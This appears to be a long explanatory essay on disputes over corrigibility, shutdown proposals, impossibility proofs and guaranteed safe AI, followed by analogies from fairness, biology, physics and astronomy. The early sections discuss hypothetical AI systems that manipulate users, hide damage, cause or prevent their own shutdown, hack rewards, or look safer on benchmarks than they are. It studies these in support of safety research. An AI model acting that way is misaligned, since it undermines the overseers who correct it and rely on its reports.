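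- *Obedience*: the chatbot would certainly shut down if the user asked, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this has to be true even if the user never actually asks.
- *Vigilance*: the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect letting the chatbot continue to be worse than shutting it down. This is a property of the user, but the chatbot has to ensure it, for example by not hiding information.
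- *Caution*: shutting the chatbot down wouldn't leave the user below neutral on average, or E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system leaves the user no worse off than neutral on average. Each condition rules out a different failure. A cleaning robot that always shuts down on request but hides the vases it has broken is obedient but does not ensure vigilance. If it carries the baby everywhere, so that shutting down would make it drop the baby, it is obedient but not cautious.

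A system is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever a vigilant user would ask it to, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, but Carey and Everitt show with an example that the converse is false. A chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user said. It shuts down whenever it should but disobeys the user, so it is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable.

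This chatbot would fail a user who simply wanted it to obey. Carey and Everitt call a system *non-obstructive* if people would do at least as well with it running as with it shut down, even if their preferences changed. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under all preference changes that don't make the user less vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

Under these definitions, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is meant to produce shutdown alignment, and does so if, among other things, the robot knows the person's values when it decides whether to shut down. Soares and colleagues wanted something closer to shutdown instructability. The two sides' claims can both be true, because the same robot could switch off when it should and still fail to switch off when we tell it to.

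Even shutdown instructability isn't quite what Soares and colleagues defined. It would allow a system to cure cancer and manipulate people into giving it more computing power, provided that people were better off overall. It also concerns only behaviour, whereas Soares and colleagues forbid *attempts* to manipulate. Researchers can therefore test for it without looking inside the system, but the test is difficult because vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the user. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write that down exactly would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

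### Proposals for shutdown

Soares and colleagues reduced corrigibility to a simpler *shutdown problem*. They wanted a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press. The function should ensure that any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise have the agent pursue its normal goal.

It is hard to decide how much shutdown should be worth to a robot. If finishing the cleaning is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the robot has a reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button, and if shutdown is worth 30, it has a reason to press the button itself. Under *utility indifference*, the designers compensate the robot for a press with exactly what it would expect if nobody pressed the button. But suppose the robot will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it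 just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The robot then gets 10 on heads and 10 in compensation on tails. It therefore has a reason to get itself switched off whenever it is unlucky. It also won't give up any value, however little, to make sure the machines it builds will shut down.

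Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (histories). A robot with such preferences would rather clean two rooms than one before a shutdown at noon, but has no preference between shutdown at noon and shutdown at midnight. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the robot will ignore the probabilities of different shutdown times when choosing what to do, and so won't give anything up to change them.

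Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents like this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They also trained agents on simple grid games, and Thorstad reports that these agents learned to choose each available game length about equally often.

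Thorstad objects that agents trained to be neutral about the length of a game are less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to lengthen the game and collect ten. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always gets ten. Cullen and colleagues use a formal definition of "Usefulness" under which both agents score perfectly, because each collects as many coins as possible for the length of game it chose. They recognise that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The remaining disagreement is about whether the extra safety is worth the lost coins.

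Thorstad also defines the shutdown problem differently. He asks only that agents shut down on request, and don't try to prevent such requests, when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A system that realised it was about to cause such a catastrophe and persuaded its operators to switch it off would meet this definition. But it would break the rule against causing the button press, which Thornley shares with Soares and colleagues.

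Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about manipulating the button only for the results. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent that respects requests might similarly prefer to continue if nobody objects and to stop if somebody does. It could also treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that an agent would need this special training only if it already cared very little about what people asked of it.

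Benavoli and colleagues also make the value of shutdown depend on whether the person has asked for it, and they add *lexical priority*, under which no amount of success at the task can outweigh a shutdown instruction. If obeying were worth 1,000 and washing a dish were worth 1, a robot with 1,001 dishes left would have a reason to disobey, but with lexical priority it would stop however many dishes were left. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this solves the shutdown problem in their formalism, though they say such preferences would be hard for a robot to learn from data about people's choices.

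*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a utility function, with an extension for the requirement about new agents. According to the paper, the modification secures obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense, but whether the agent keeps people informed and makes shutdown harmless depends on the original goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. The theorem covers agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards and can permanently replace those rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any they could normally earn. A critic who cites the theorem against another proposal would first have to check that the proposal is about such agents.

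## All systems or some system: the dispute about impossibility proofs and guarantees

The theorem that no single reward function can meet all five corrigibility requirements is one of many impossibility results in AI safety. Some researchers prove that no procedure can check whether every AI system is aligned, while others propose building systems with safety guarantees. Many of these claims are compatible, because a procedure that can't work for all systems may still work for some.

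The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. On an ordinary street, for every front door there is a key that opens it, but there is no key that opens every front door. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". If d is a door and k is a key, then ∀d ∃k (k opens d) is true and ∃k ∀d (k opens d) is false, although the formulas differ only in the order of ∀d and ∃k.

### Why no program can check every program

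Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out which will happen, given any program and its input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, using the example of a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. If an author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue lists, the catalogue will be wrong about that book. Similarly, if a program solved the halting problem, we could write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's own code, then does the opposite of what the first one predicts.

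*Rice's theorem* extends this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever print the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to alignment. They represent people's values by a judge function J(i, o), which is 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't. A model M is aligned, or A(M), if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i. By Rice's theorem, no verifier V gives the right verdict on every model:

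¬∃V ∀M [V(M) = 1 ↔ A(M)]

Here ¬ means "it is not the case that" and ↔ means "exactly when". But developers don't need to verify every possible model, including ones that someone designed to fool them. They can choose a model that is easy to verify. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the researchers say explicitly that the lack of a general method doesn't make it impossible to construct a provably aligned AI. Their second claim is

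∃M ∃p [p is a proof of A(M)]

To build such a model, they start with any model that always halts and run the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system releases a replacement that the judge is known to accept. For example, a cleaning robot that tried to enter the nursery would wait instead. The proof is very short, because every released output is either one the judge has accepted or the replacement.

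The two formulas don't conflict, since the first is about one verifier for all models and the second needs only one model. Swapping the quantifiers in the first claim also removes the impossibility. For every model, there is a verifier that is right about that model, because either a program that always prints "aligned" or one that always prints "misaligned" will be correct, though we may not know which.

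Halting matters because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts, and in theory we could check it by trying every input. There are about a million possible inputs of 20 bits, but more of 300 bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A network that runs in a loop as an agent might never halt, so Melo and colleagues recommend forcing it to stop after a limited number of steps. They also point out that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned. Someone still has to write the judge function, which they consider the main practical difficulty.

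Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the language models people use today. Agarwal (2026) explains in *No Certificate for Alignment* that these models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, whereas the theorem requires systems that can carry out any computation. For ordinary networks, the obstacle is that exact verification is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

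Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can be sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (never reject an aligned one) and fast for every system, though any two are possible together. In one experiment, a sound and fast verifier checked whether a small network's output stayed above a limit. It certified up to 49% of the intended region but gave no verdict once the area reached 64%. A developer could use a verifier like this and redesign any system it failed to certify.

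Part of Agarwal's argument is also limited to verifiers that learn about a system by trying inputs. Suppose one classifier answers yes to numbers above 0.04 and another to numbers above 0.06, and only thresholds up to 0.05 count as aligned. Tests on numbers outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish the two. But a verifier that could read the threshold from the code would only need to compare it with 0.05.

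### A hidden "always"

Sometimes the word "every" is inside a definition. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that a safe and trusted system can't be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Safe" means that the system never makes a false claim, "trusted" means that people assume it is safe, and "AGI" means that it always matches or exceeds human capability. The proof relies on tasks that a person can easily solve and the system can't. A system could therefore beat people at nearly everything, never make a false claim, and still not count as an AGI. The paper notes that people may use more practical definitions.

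Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" when there are many possible situations and only limited samples of them, because the samples will miss some rare but harmful ones. This doesn't make reward hacking inevitable in any particular situation, and Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

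People can easily drop these qualifications when they repeat a result. *The Verification Gap*, a forum post, accurately cites Melo and colleagues for the claim that no universal algorithm can guarantee future safe behaviour. Melo and colleagues reject the same claim without the word "universal".

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that Melo and colleagues have moved the problem without solving it. He accepts that we can in principle check one fixed, finite system. But no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite hardware configurations, and he thinks an AGI needs that broader guarantee because it could modify itself into any of them.

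He also proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next change will preserve its safety status. From this he concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This conclusion doesn't follow if he means it to apply to each system separately.

For example, suppose the safety property is that a program always gives an answer, and the program replaces itself with a new version every night. On any input, the new version first runs the old version on the input 0. If the old version answers 0 or never finishes, the new version never answers anything. Otherwise, the new version adds one to the old version's answer to the current input. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every starting program. But a program that answers 1 to everything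 today will answer 2 to everything tomorrow, 3 the day after, and so on. It never stops changing, and it will clearly always give an answer. The theorem therefore does not rule out a self-modifying system that accepts only changes it can prove to be safe, although nobody has shown that a very capable system could improve much under that restriction.

### What a guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

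Let W be the set of all the ways the world could behave according to the model, and let S(π, w) mean that policy π meets the specification if the world behaves in way w. In the simplest case, the verifier proves

∀w ∈ W: S(π, w)

People want S(π, w\*) to hold, where w\* is how the world actually behaves. The proof guarantees this only if w\* is in W. Suppose engineers assume that a cleaning robot's wheels never slip more than 10 cm, and prove that the robot will never enter the nursery if it is programmed to stay 20 cm from the door. On a freshly polished floor, it slips 30 cm and goes in. The proof is still correct, but W didn't include slips that long. The engineers could allow for longer slips and keep the robot further away, but if they allowed for slips of any length, they might have to keep it switched off.

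In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson interprets advocates of this approach as promising failure rates of 0% in the physical world. He compares this with the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson concludes that the best we can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods.

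*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model and denies that the approach promises 100% safety. This part of the dispute is verbal. We can say a system has a guarantee₁ if it meets the specification everywhere in W, and a guarantee₂ if it meets it in the actual world. Both sides agree that a proof by itself provides only a guarantee₁. They still disagree about whether anyone can build a world model that includes the actual world and is narrow enough that a useful system could meet the specification everywhere in it.

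Dickson doubts it, because the most serious threats involve people and other complicated systems. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm someone, we would have to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The response is that a model can be accurate without being exact. We could check whether any of the virus's proteins might help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but mistakes of that kind are safe. According to the response, the approach isn't promising for chatbots. The response recommends it for areas people understand better, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

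The discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* shows that the same problem can arise in software. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, dismissed the halting problem as an objection because "we don't need to verify general software". Engineers can design software to be verifiable. Another commenter agreed that this could work for a program's own behavior, such as never running two motors in opposite directions, but asked how anyone could prove that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. That proof would require a model of every system the program might affect.

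Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for 100 steps has at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of being safe in the actual world. For 1,000 steps, the figure falls to 37%. But the proof can't establish the 0.1% bound, because that is a claim about the actual world.

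They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict that one harmful plan will work, while a verifier has to rule out every way an approved plan could cause harm. The attacker's model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret.

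Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the approach just moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers studied particular threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points can be true, and if they are, the remaining question is which kind of work would reduce risk more.

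### Solvable in which sense?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that even the guarantees of Dalrymple and colleagues depend on a sufficiently accurate world model, which is a strong assumption in a changing environment. Großmann also argues that "alignment" has no single, stable target. But the paper's case against solvability applies even if people agree on a target, because nobody can generally guarantee that a system will meet it across open-ended conditions.

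Großmann cites results like Agarwal's, which count against a general procedure for certifying systems, but acknowledges that these results concern the worst case and that narrow problems may be solvable. The paper also reviews evidence that training and monitoring fail. In one experiment, models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that these benchmarks can make a model look safer than it is. Such evidence is a good reason to distrust current methods, but it doesn't show that no better method exists.

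Großmann's reply to people who would settle for approximate alignment is that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the failures are and whether they spread. The arguments therefore support the claim that alignment isn't solvable in the sense of having a general guarantee. They don't show that people can't build an aligned system, or even that they can't prove a particular system safe relative to a stated model. (The "nor sufficient" in the title is a separate claim, that individually aligned systems could still harm society through their interactions.)

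Other people set a lower standard for solving the problem. According to *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, we solve it if we build superintelligent agents, avoid the bad forms of AI takeover, and get the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. This definition doesn't require a proof, so a society could meet it using methods it never fully verified.

An even weaker sense appeared in replies to the forum question *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*. One person took the claim to mean that a solution exists among the mathematical possibilities, whether or not humans can find it. Another took it to mean that alignment is solved in some logically possible world. He gave the deliberately odd example that alignment might be solvable only if nobody had assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which would make it solvable in principle but not by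 us. The questioner had in mind a much more demanding sense, in which control over an AGI's components, even as they change, guarantees a minimum probability of avoiding human extinction.

Großmann's arguments challenge the questioner's version because it requires a lasting guarantee. They don't challenge the claim about logically possible worlds, which even very pessimistic researchers can accept. Yudkowsky has said that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. An optimist could agree with him about that and still disagree about whether researchers will discover what is in the textbook before someone builds a superintelligence without it.

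## How disputes over definitions ended in other sciences

Alignment researchers are still arguing about coherence, reward-seeking, inner alignment, corrigibility and guarantees. Some similar arguments in other fields have ended or at least changed. Statisticians proved that two definitions of fairness conflict, biologists showed that two theories were mathematically equivalent, a mathematician declared that a long dispute in physics was about words, and astronomers voted on a definition.

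### A theorem: the COMPAS risk score

Many American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Northpointe's program COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black people, and Northpointe denied it.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the risk scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

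| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who didn't reoffend, proportion labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, proportion labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, proportion who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected that black people who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white people who did not reoffend to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label meant about the same thing for each race, since roughly 60% of the people who got it reoffended, whether they were black or white. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found that individual scores also meant about the same thing for each race. Among defendants who scored 7, 61% of black people and 60%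 of white people reoffended. Both sides had access to this evidence, and ProPublica's own tables included the figures that supported Northpointe's defence, so they were not disagreeing about the facts.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how a score can pass one test of fairness and fail the other. Her explanation is an equation that holds for any group of people and any label that sorts them into high and low risk:

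FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the *base rate*, the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the proportion of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the proportion of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk label anyway.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the proportion of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.

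Suppose a high-risk label has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend, and 65% of them (325) have the label. Those 325 make up 60% of everyone with the label, so about 217 of the 500 people who don't reoffend (43%) also have it. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 400 people reoffend and 260 of them have the label. About 173 of the 600 people who don't reoffend (29%) also have it. The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.43 and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.29.

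If a label is equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, it can't also make both kinds of error equally often in the two groups, unless it never wrongly marks anyone as high risk. Four research teams had independently reached this conclusion by the end of 2016, according to ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*.

The subscript gambit would have shown that COMPAS was fair in Northpointe's sense and unfair in ProPublica's. The theorem shows that no realistic score could have been fair in both senses with these base rates, so "you're both right" was a poor way to end the argument. Each side could also use the arithmetic for its own purposes. Northpointe had already described the unequal errors as a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". Wisconsin's State Public Defender (2017) wrote that the research supported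 a racial bias challenge to COMPAS.

The dispute shifted to which error matters. Northpointe said ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. In its response, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants would violate equal treatment. But they also thought the unequal errors were a reason to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

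Chouldechova shows that the harm depends on what a court does with the label. If a high-risk label added a year to everyone's sentence, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would serve about eleven weeks longer, on average, than white defendants who wouldn't. If the label instead got people extra help, the same errors would have a very different effect. She also considers equalising the false positive rates while keeping the label equally reliable for both groups, which would require the label to miss about 70% of black reoffenders. In at least some cases, she prefers to let the label's reliability differ between groups.

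Some factual questions also remained. The score predicts arrests, and police may arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same offences. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall measured reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

The theorem took only a few months, but statisticians had proved something very similar before. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s argued about whether educational and employment tests were fair to black people. In 1971 Richard Darlington put the competing definitions into one formalism and proved that two of them conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups don't differ in what it predicts. He suggested replacing "cultural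 fairness" with "cultural optimality", so that people would have to say openly how much accuracy they would give up for other goals. Research on definitions of fairness seems to have stopped soon after 1976 without agreement, and computer scientists later reinvented several of the definitions.

Researchers are still looking for ways around the conflict. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports experiments on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting definitions at once. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can be equally reliable and make errors equally often for both groups if people change their behaviour in response. Chouldechova's equation still applies, so such a rule must in effect equalize the groups' base rates. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when two groups' data differ,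 a model that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria still violates some other criterion. Broward County, meanwhile, told ProPublica that it had changed nothing about how it used the scores.

### An equivalence: kin selection and group selection

Biologists have long asked how natural selection could favour animals that help others to their own disadvantage. According to the theory of *kin selection*, which W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, a gene for helping can spread because relatives often carry copies of it. Under his rule, such a gene spreads if rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related (1/2 for full siblings), b is the number of extra offspring the helped animal has, and c is the number the helper loses. According to the theory of *group selection*, helpers do worse than selfish members of their own group, but groups with many helpers do better than groups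 with few.

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in the journal *Nature*, writing that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The next year, 137 biologists signed a reply that accused them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory. Other defenders insisted that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions at all. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, argue that both claims about the rule are true, because biologists use its name for at least three different rules:

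- In the *special* version, b and c are fixed payoffs. This version is exact when the effects of helping simply add up, but can fail when they don't.
- In the *general* version, b and c are statistical averages (regression coefficients) that researchers calculate from the whole population. This version is always true.
- The *approximate* version estimates those averages on the assumption that selection is weak. Biologists who study kin selection use it most often.

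Nowak and colleagues meant the special version, and their critics meant the general one. Suppose animals live in pairs, and helping costs the helper 2 offspring and gives its partner 3. If both help, each gets 2 extra. Half of the animals are paired with relatives that have the same variant of the gene for helping, and the rest have random partners, so relatedness, r, is 1/2. The special version predicts that helping won't spread, because ½ × 3 is less than 2.

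But suppose 20% of the animals carry the gene. A carrier's partner is also a carrier 60% of the time, so a carrier gains 0.6 × (3 + 2) − 2 = 1 on average. A non-carrier's partner is a carrier 10% of the time, so a non-carrier gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, and helping spreads. The general version correctly predicts this because the regression divides the bonus between the benefit and the cost, making b 3.8 and c 1.2. Half of 3.8 is 1.9, which is more than 1.2.

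We can get the same result from group selection by treating each pair as a group. Both methods start with the covariance between carrying the gene and having offspring, which is positive when the gene is spreading. They divide it up differently:

| Method | Favours helping | Opposes helping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Benefits from related partners: 0.304 | Costs to helpers: −0.192 | 0.112 |
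| Group selection | Differences between pairs: 0.312 | Differences within pairs: −0.200 | 0.112 |

Biologists in the 1960s and 1970s mostly treated kin selection and group selection as rival claims about nature. By 2015, according to Birch and Okasha, most specialists seemed to accept that the two theories were equivalent. Some still disagreed, including Matthijs van Veelen, who argued that group selection is the more general theory. Birch and Okasha reply that this is true only if "kin selection" means the special version of Hamilton's rule. But they accept that the equivalence is limited, because the group method needs separate groups and many animals don't live in them.

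Some people accept the mathematics but deny that it settles the dispute. Nowak and colleagues object that in the general version, b and c describe the whole population instead of the behaviour, and so explain nothing. In the example, if 80% of the animals carried the gene, b would be 4.2 and c would be 0.8, although helping would have the same effects on each pair. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, partly agrees. He compares the general rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but doesn't explain why anyone won. He still thinks the rule is useful for classifying explanations. For example, if selection favours a costly behaviour, biologists know to look for something that makes helpers likely to benefit other carriers.

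Two theories can also give the same total but describe different causes. Birch (2015), in *Where does altruism come from*, suggests stating the causes each theory assumes, so that biologists can test which process is occurring in a given case. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found that the general rule's cost didn't match what an imagined experiment would measure. In the example of the pairs of animals, the rule's cost is 1.2 offspring, but a randomly chosen animal made to start helping would lose 1.6 on average.

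Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, adds that biologists can construct many rules like Hamilton's that are all true of every population, so being always true is no reason to prefer one of them. He recommends choosing the rule whose quantities stay constant when the population changes. In the example, a longer rule with a separate term for the bonus would meet this standard, because the benefit would stay at 3 and the cost at 2 however common the gene was.

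Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality*, write that theorists will keep debating whether the approaches are exactly equivalent, but that other biologists want to know whether the difference matters for biology. The argument was still going on in November 2026, when Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defended Hamilton's theory against a proposal to replace one of its main concepts in textbooks. Separating the three versions explained the contradiction of 2010, but biologists still disagree about what makes a rule explanatory and how much relatedness matters in particular cases, such as the evolution of insect colonies.

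### A verdict: the vis viva controversy

René Descartes taught that the total "quantity of motion" in the universe, the size of each body multiplied by its speed, never changes. His followers also used it to measure a moving body's force. In 1686 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that they were wrong, and he later called his measure *vis viva*, Latin for "living force". In modern notation, the Cartesians measured force by mv and Leibniz by mv², although neither side had Newton's concept of mass and Descartes ignored the direction of motion.

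Leibniz assumed that it takes the same force to raise a 1-pound weight 4 feet as to raise a 4-pound weight 1 foot, and that each weight regains that force when it falls. Galileo had shown that a body falling four times as far lands at twice the speed. So if the heavy weight lands at speed 1, the light one lands at speed 2. The Cartesian measure gives 4 for the heavy weight and 2 for the light one, while Leibniz's measure gives 4 for both.

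But the Cartesians could also point to a real effect, the time a moving body takes to stop. Suppose a ball rolls at 4 metres per second onto grass that slows it by 2 metres per second every second. It stops after 2 seconds, having travelled 4 metres at an average speed of 2 metres per second. At 8 metres per second, the same ball takes 4 seconds to stop and travels 16 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the stopping time and quadruples the stopping distance. So "force" is proportional to mv if it means how long a body can keep moving against a given resistance, and to mv² if it means how far the body can go.

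In his *Traité de dynamique* of 1743, Jean d'Alembert argued that people had no clear idea of force beyond its effects, so everyone should be free to choose which effect to measure. He considered any remaining disagreement either a futile discussion of metaphysics or a dispute about words, which he thought even less worthy of philosophers. Historians long accepted that he had settled the matter. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell wrote that d'Alembert had declared the controversy to be "as it truly was, a mere question of words", and that it then stopped mattering to mathematicians.

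Later historians have challenged both parts of this story. The controversy didn't end in 1743. D'Alembert wrote in the first edition that the question had divided mathematicians for twenty years, and he changed this to thirty in the second edition, in 1758. Joseph-Louis Lagrange raised the question again in 1788, more than a century after Leibniz's first paper.

The dispute was partly factual, because the two sides also disagreed about which quantity stays the same when bodies collide. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 2 kg ball at rest, and both balls are perfectly elastic. The first ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the second moves off at 2. The total of mass times speed, ignoring direction, rises from 3 to 5, so Descartes was wrong that this total stays the same, however anyone defines "force". If we count backward motion as negative, the total stays at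 3, and the total of mv² stays at 9. Christiaan Huygens had published these results in 1669, before Leibniz entered the argument.

Soft bodies were a problem for Leibniz because when two equal lumps of clay collide head-on at the same speed, they stop, and their vis viva seems to disappear. Leibniz said that it passed into invisible movements of the clay's smallest parts. This was an empirical claim, but nobody could test it properly until physicists in the 1840s measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Mathematicians also disagreed about whether to treat the conservation of vis viva as a basic principle or derive it from others, which mattered in solving problems such as the motion of a pendulum with several weights.

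Physicists now call mv *momentum* and half of mv² *kinetic energy*, and use "force" for the push or pull that changes a body's motion. Nobody has to decide which quantity is the true measure of force, and students learn to use momentum for questions about how long a force acts and kinetic energy for questions about the distance over which it acts. Physicists took more than 150 years to reach this point, partly because they had to find out what happens to kinetic energy when a collision deforms a soft material such as clay.

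### A vote: the definition of "planet"

Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until 2006. The year before, a team had announced Eris, an icy body that seemed to be slightly larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, there was at least as much reason to call Eris one, and astronomers expected to find more bodies like it. The International Astronomical Union, which approves the names of objects in space, had a practical reason to decide whether Eris was a planet, because different committees of its members named planets and minor bodies.

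At the union's meeting in Prague that August, a committee first proposed a definition based mainly on roundness, which would have immediately raised the number of planets from nine to twelve. After about a week of argument, members voted for a narrower one. A planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet", which the union doesn't count as a kind of planet.

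The two sides had no important disagreement about Pluto's size, shape or orbit. They disagreed about how to use the word "planet", and a vote can settle that if people accept the result. Most people did, and textbooks and museums soon listed eight planets. The process took little more than a year from the announcement of Eris.

Many planetary scientists didn't accept the definition, though. Fewer than 5% of the union's members had voted on it, and about 300 scientists signed a petition rejecting it. Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, was one of its strongest critics. In 2017 he and several colleagues proposed counting any round body smaller than a star as a planet, whatever it orbits. The solar system would then have more than a hundred planets, including the Moon.

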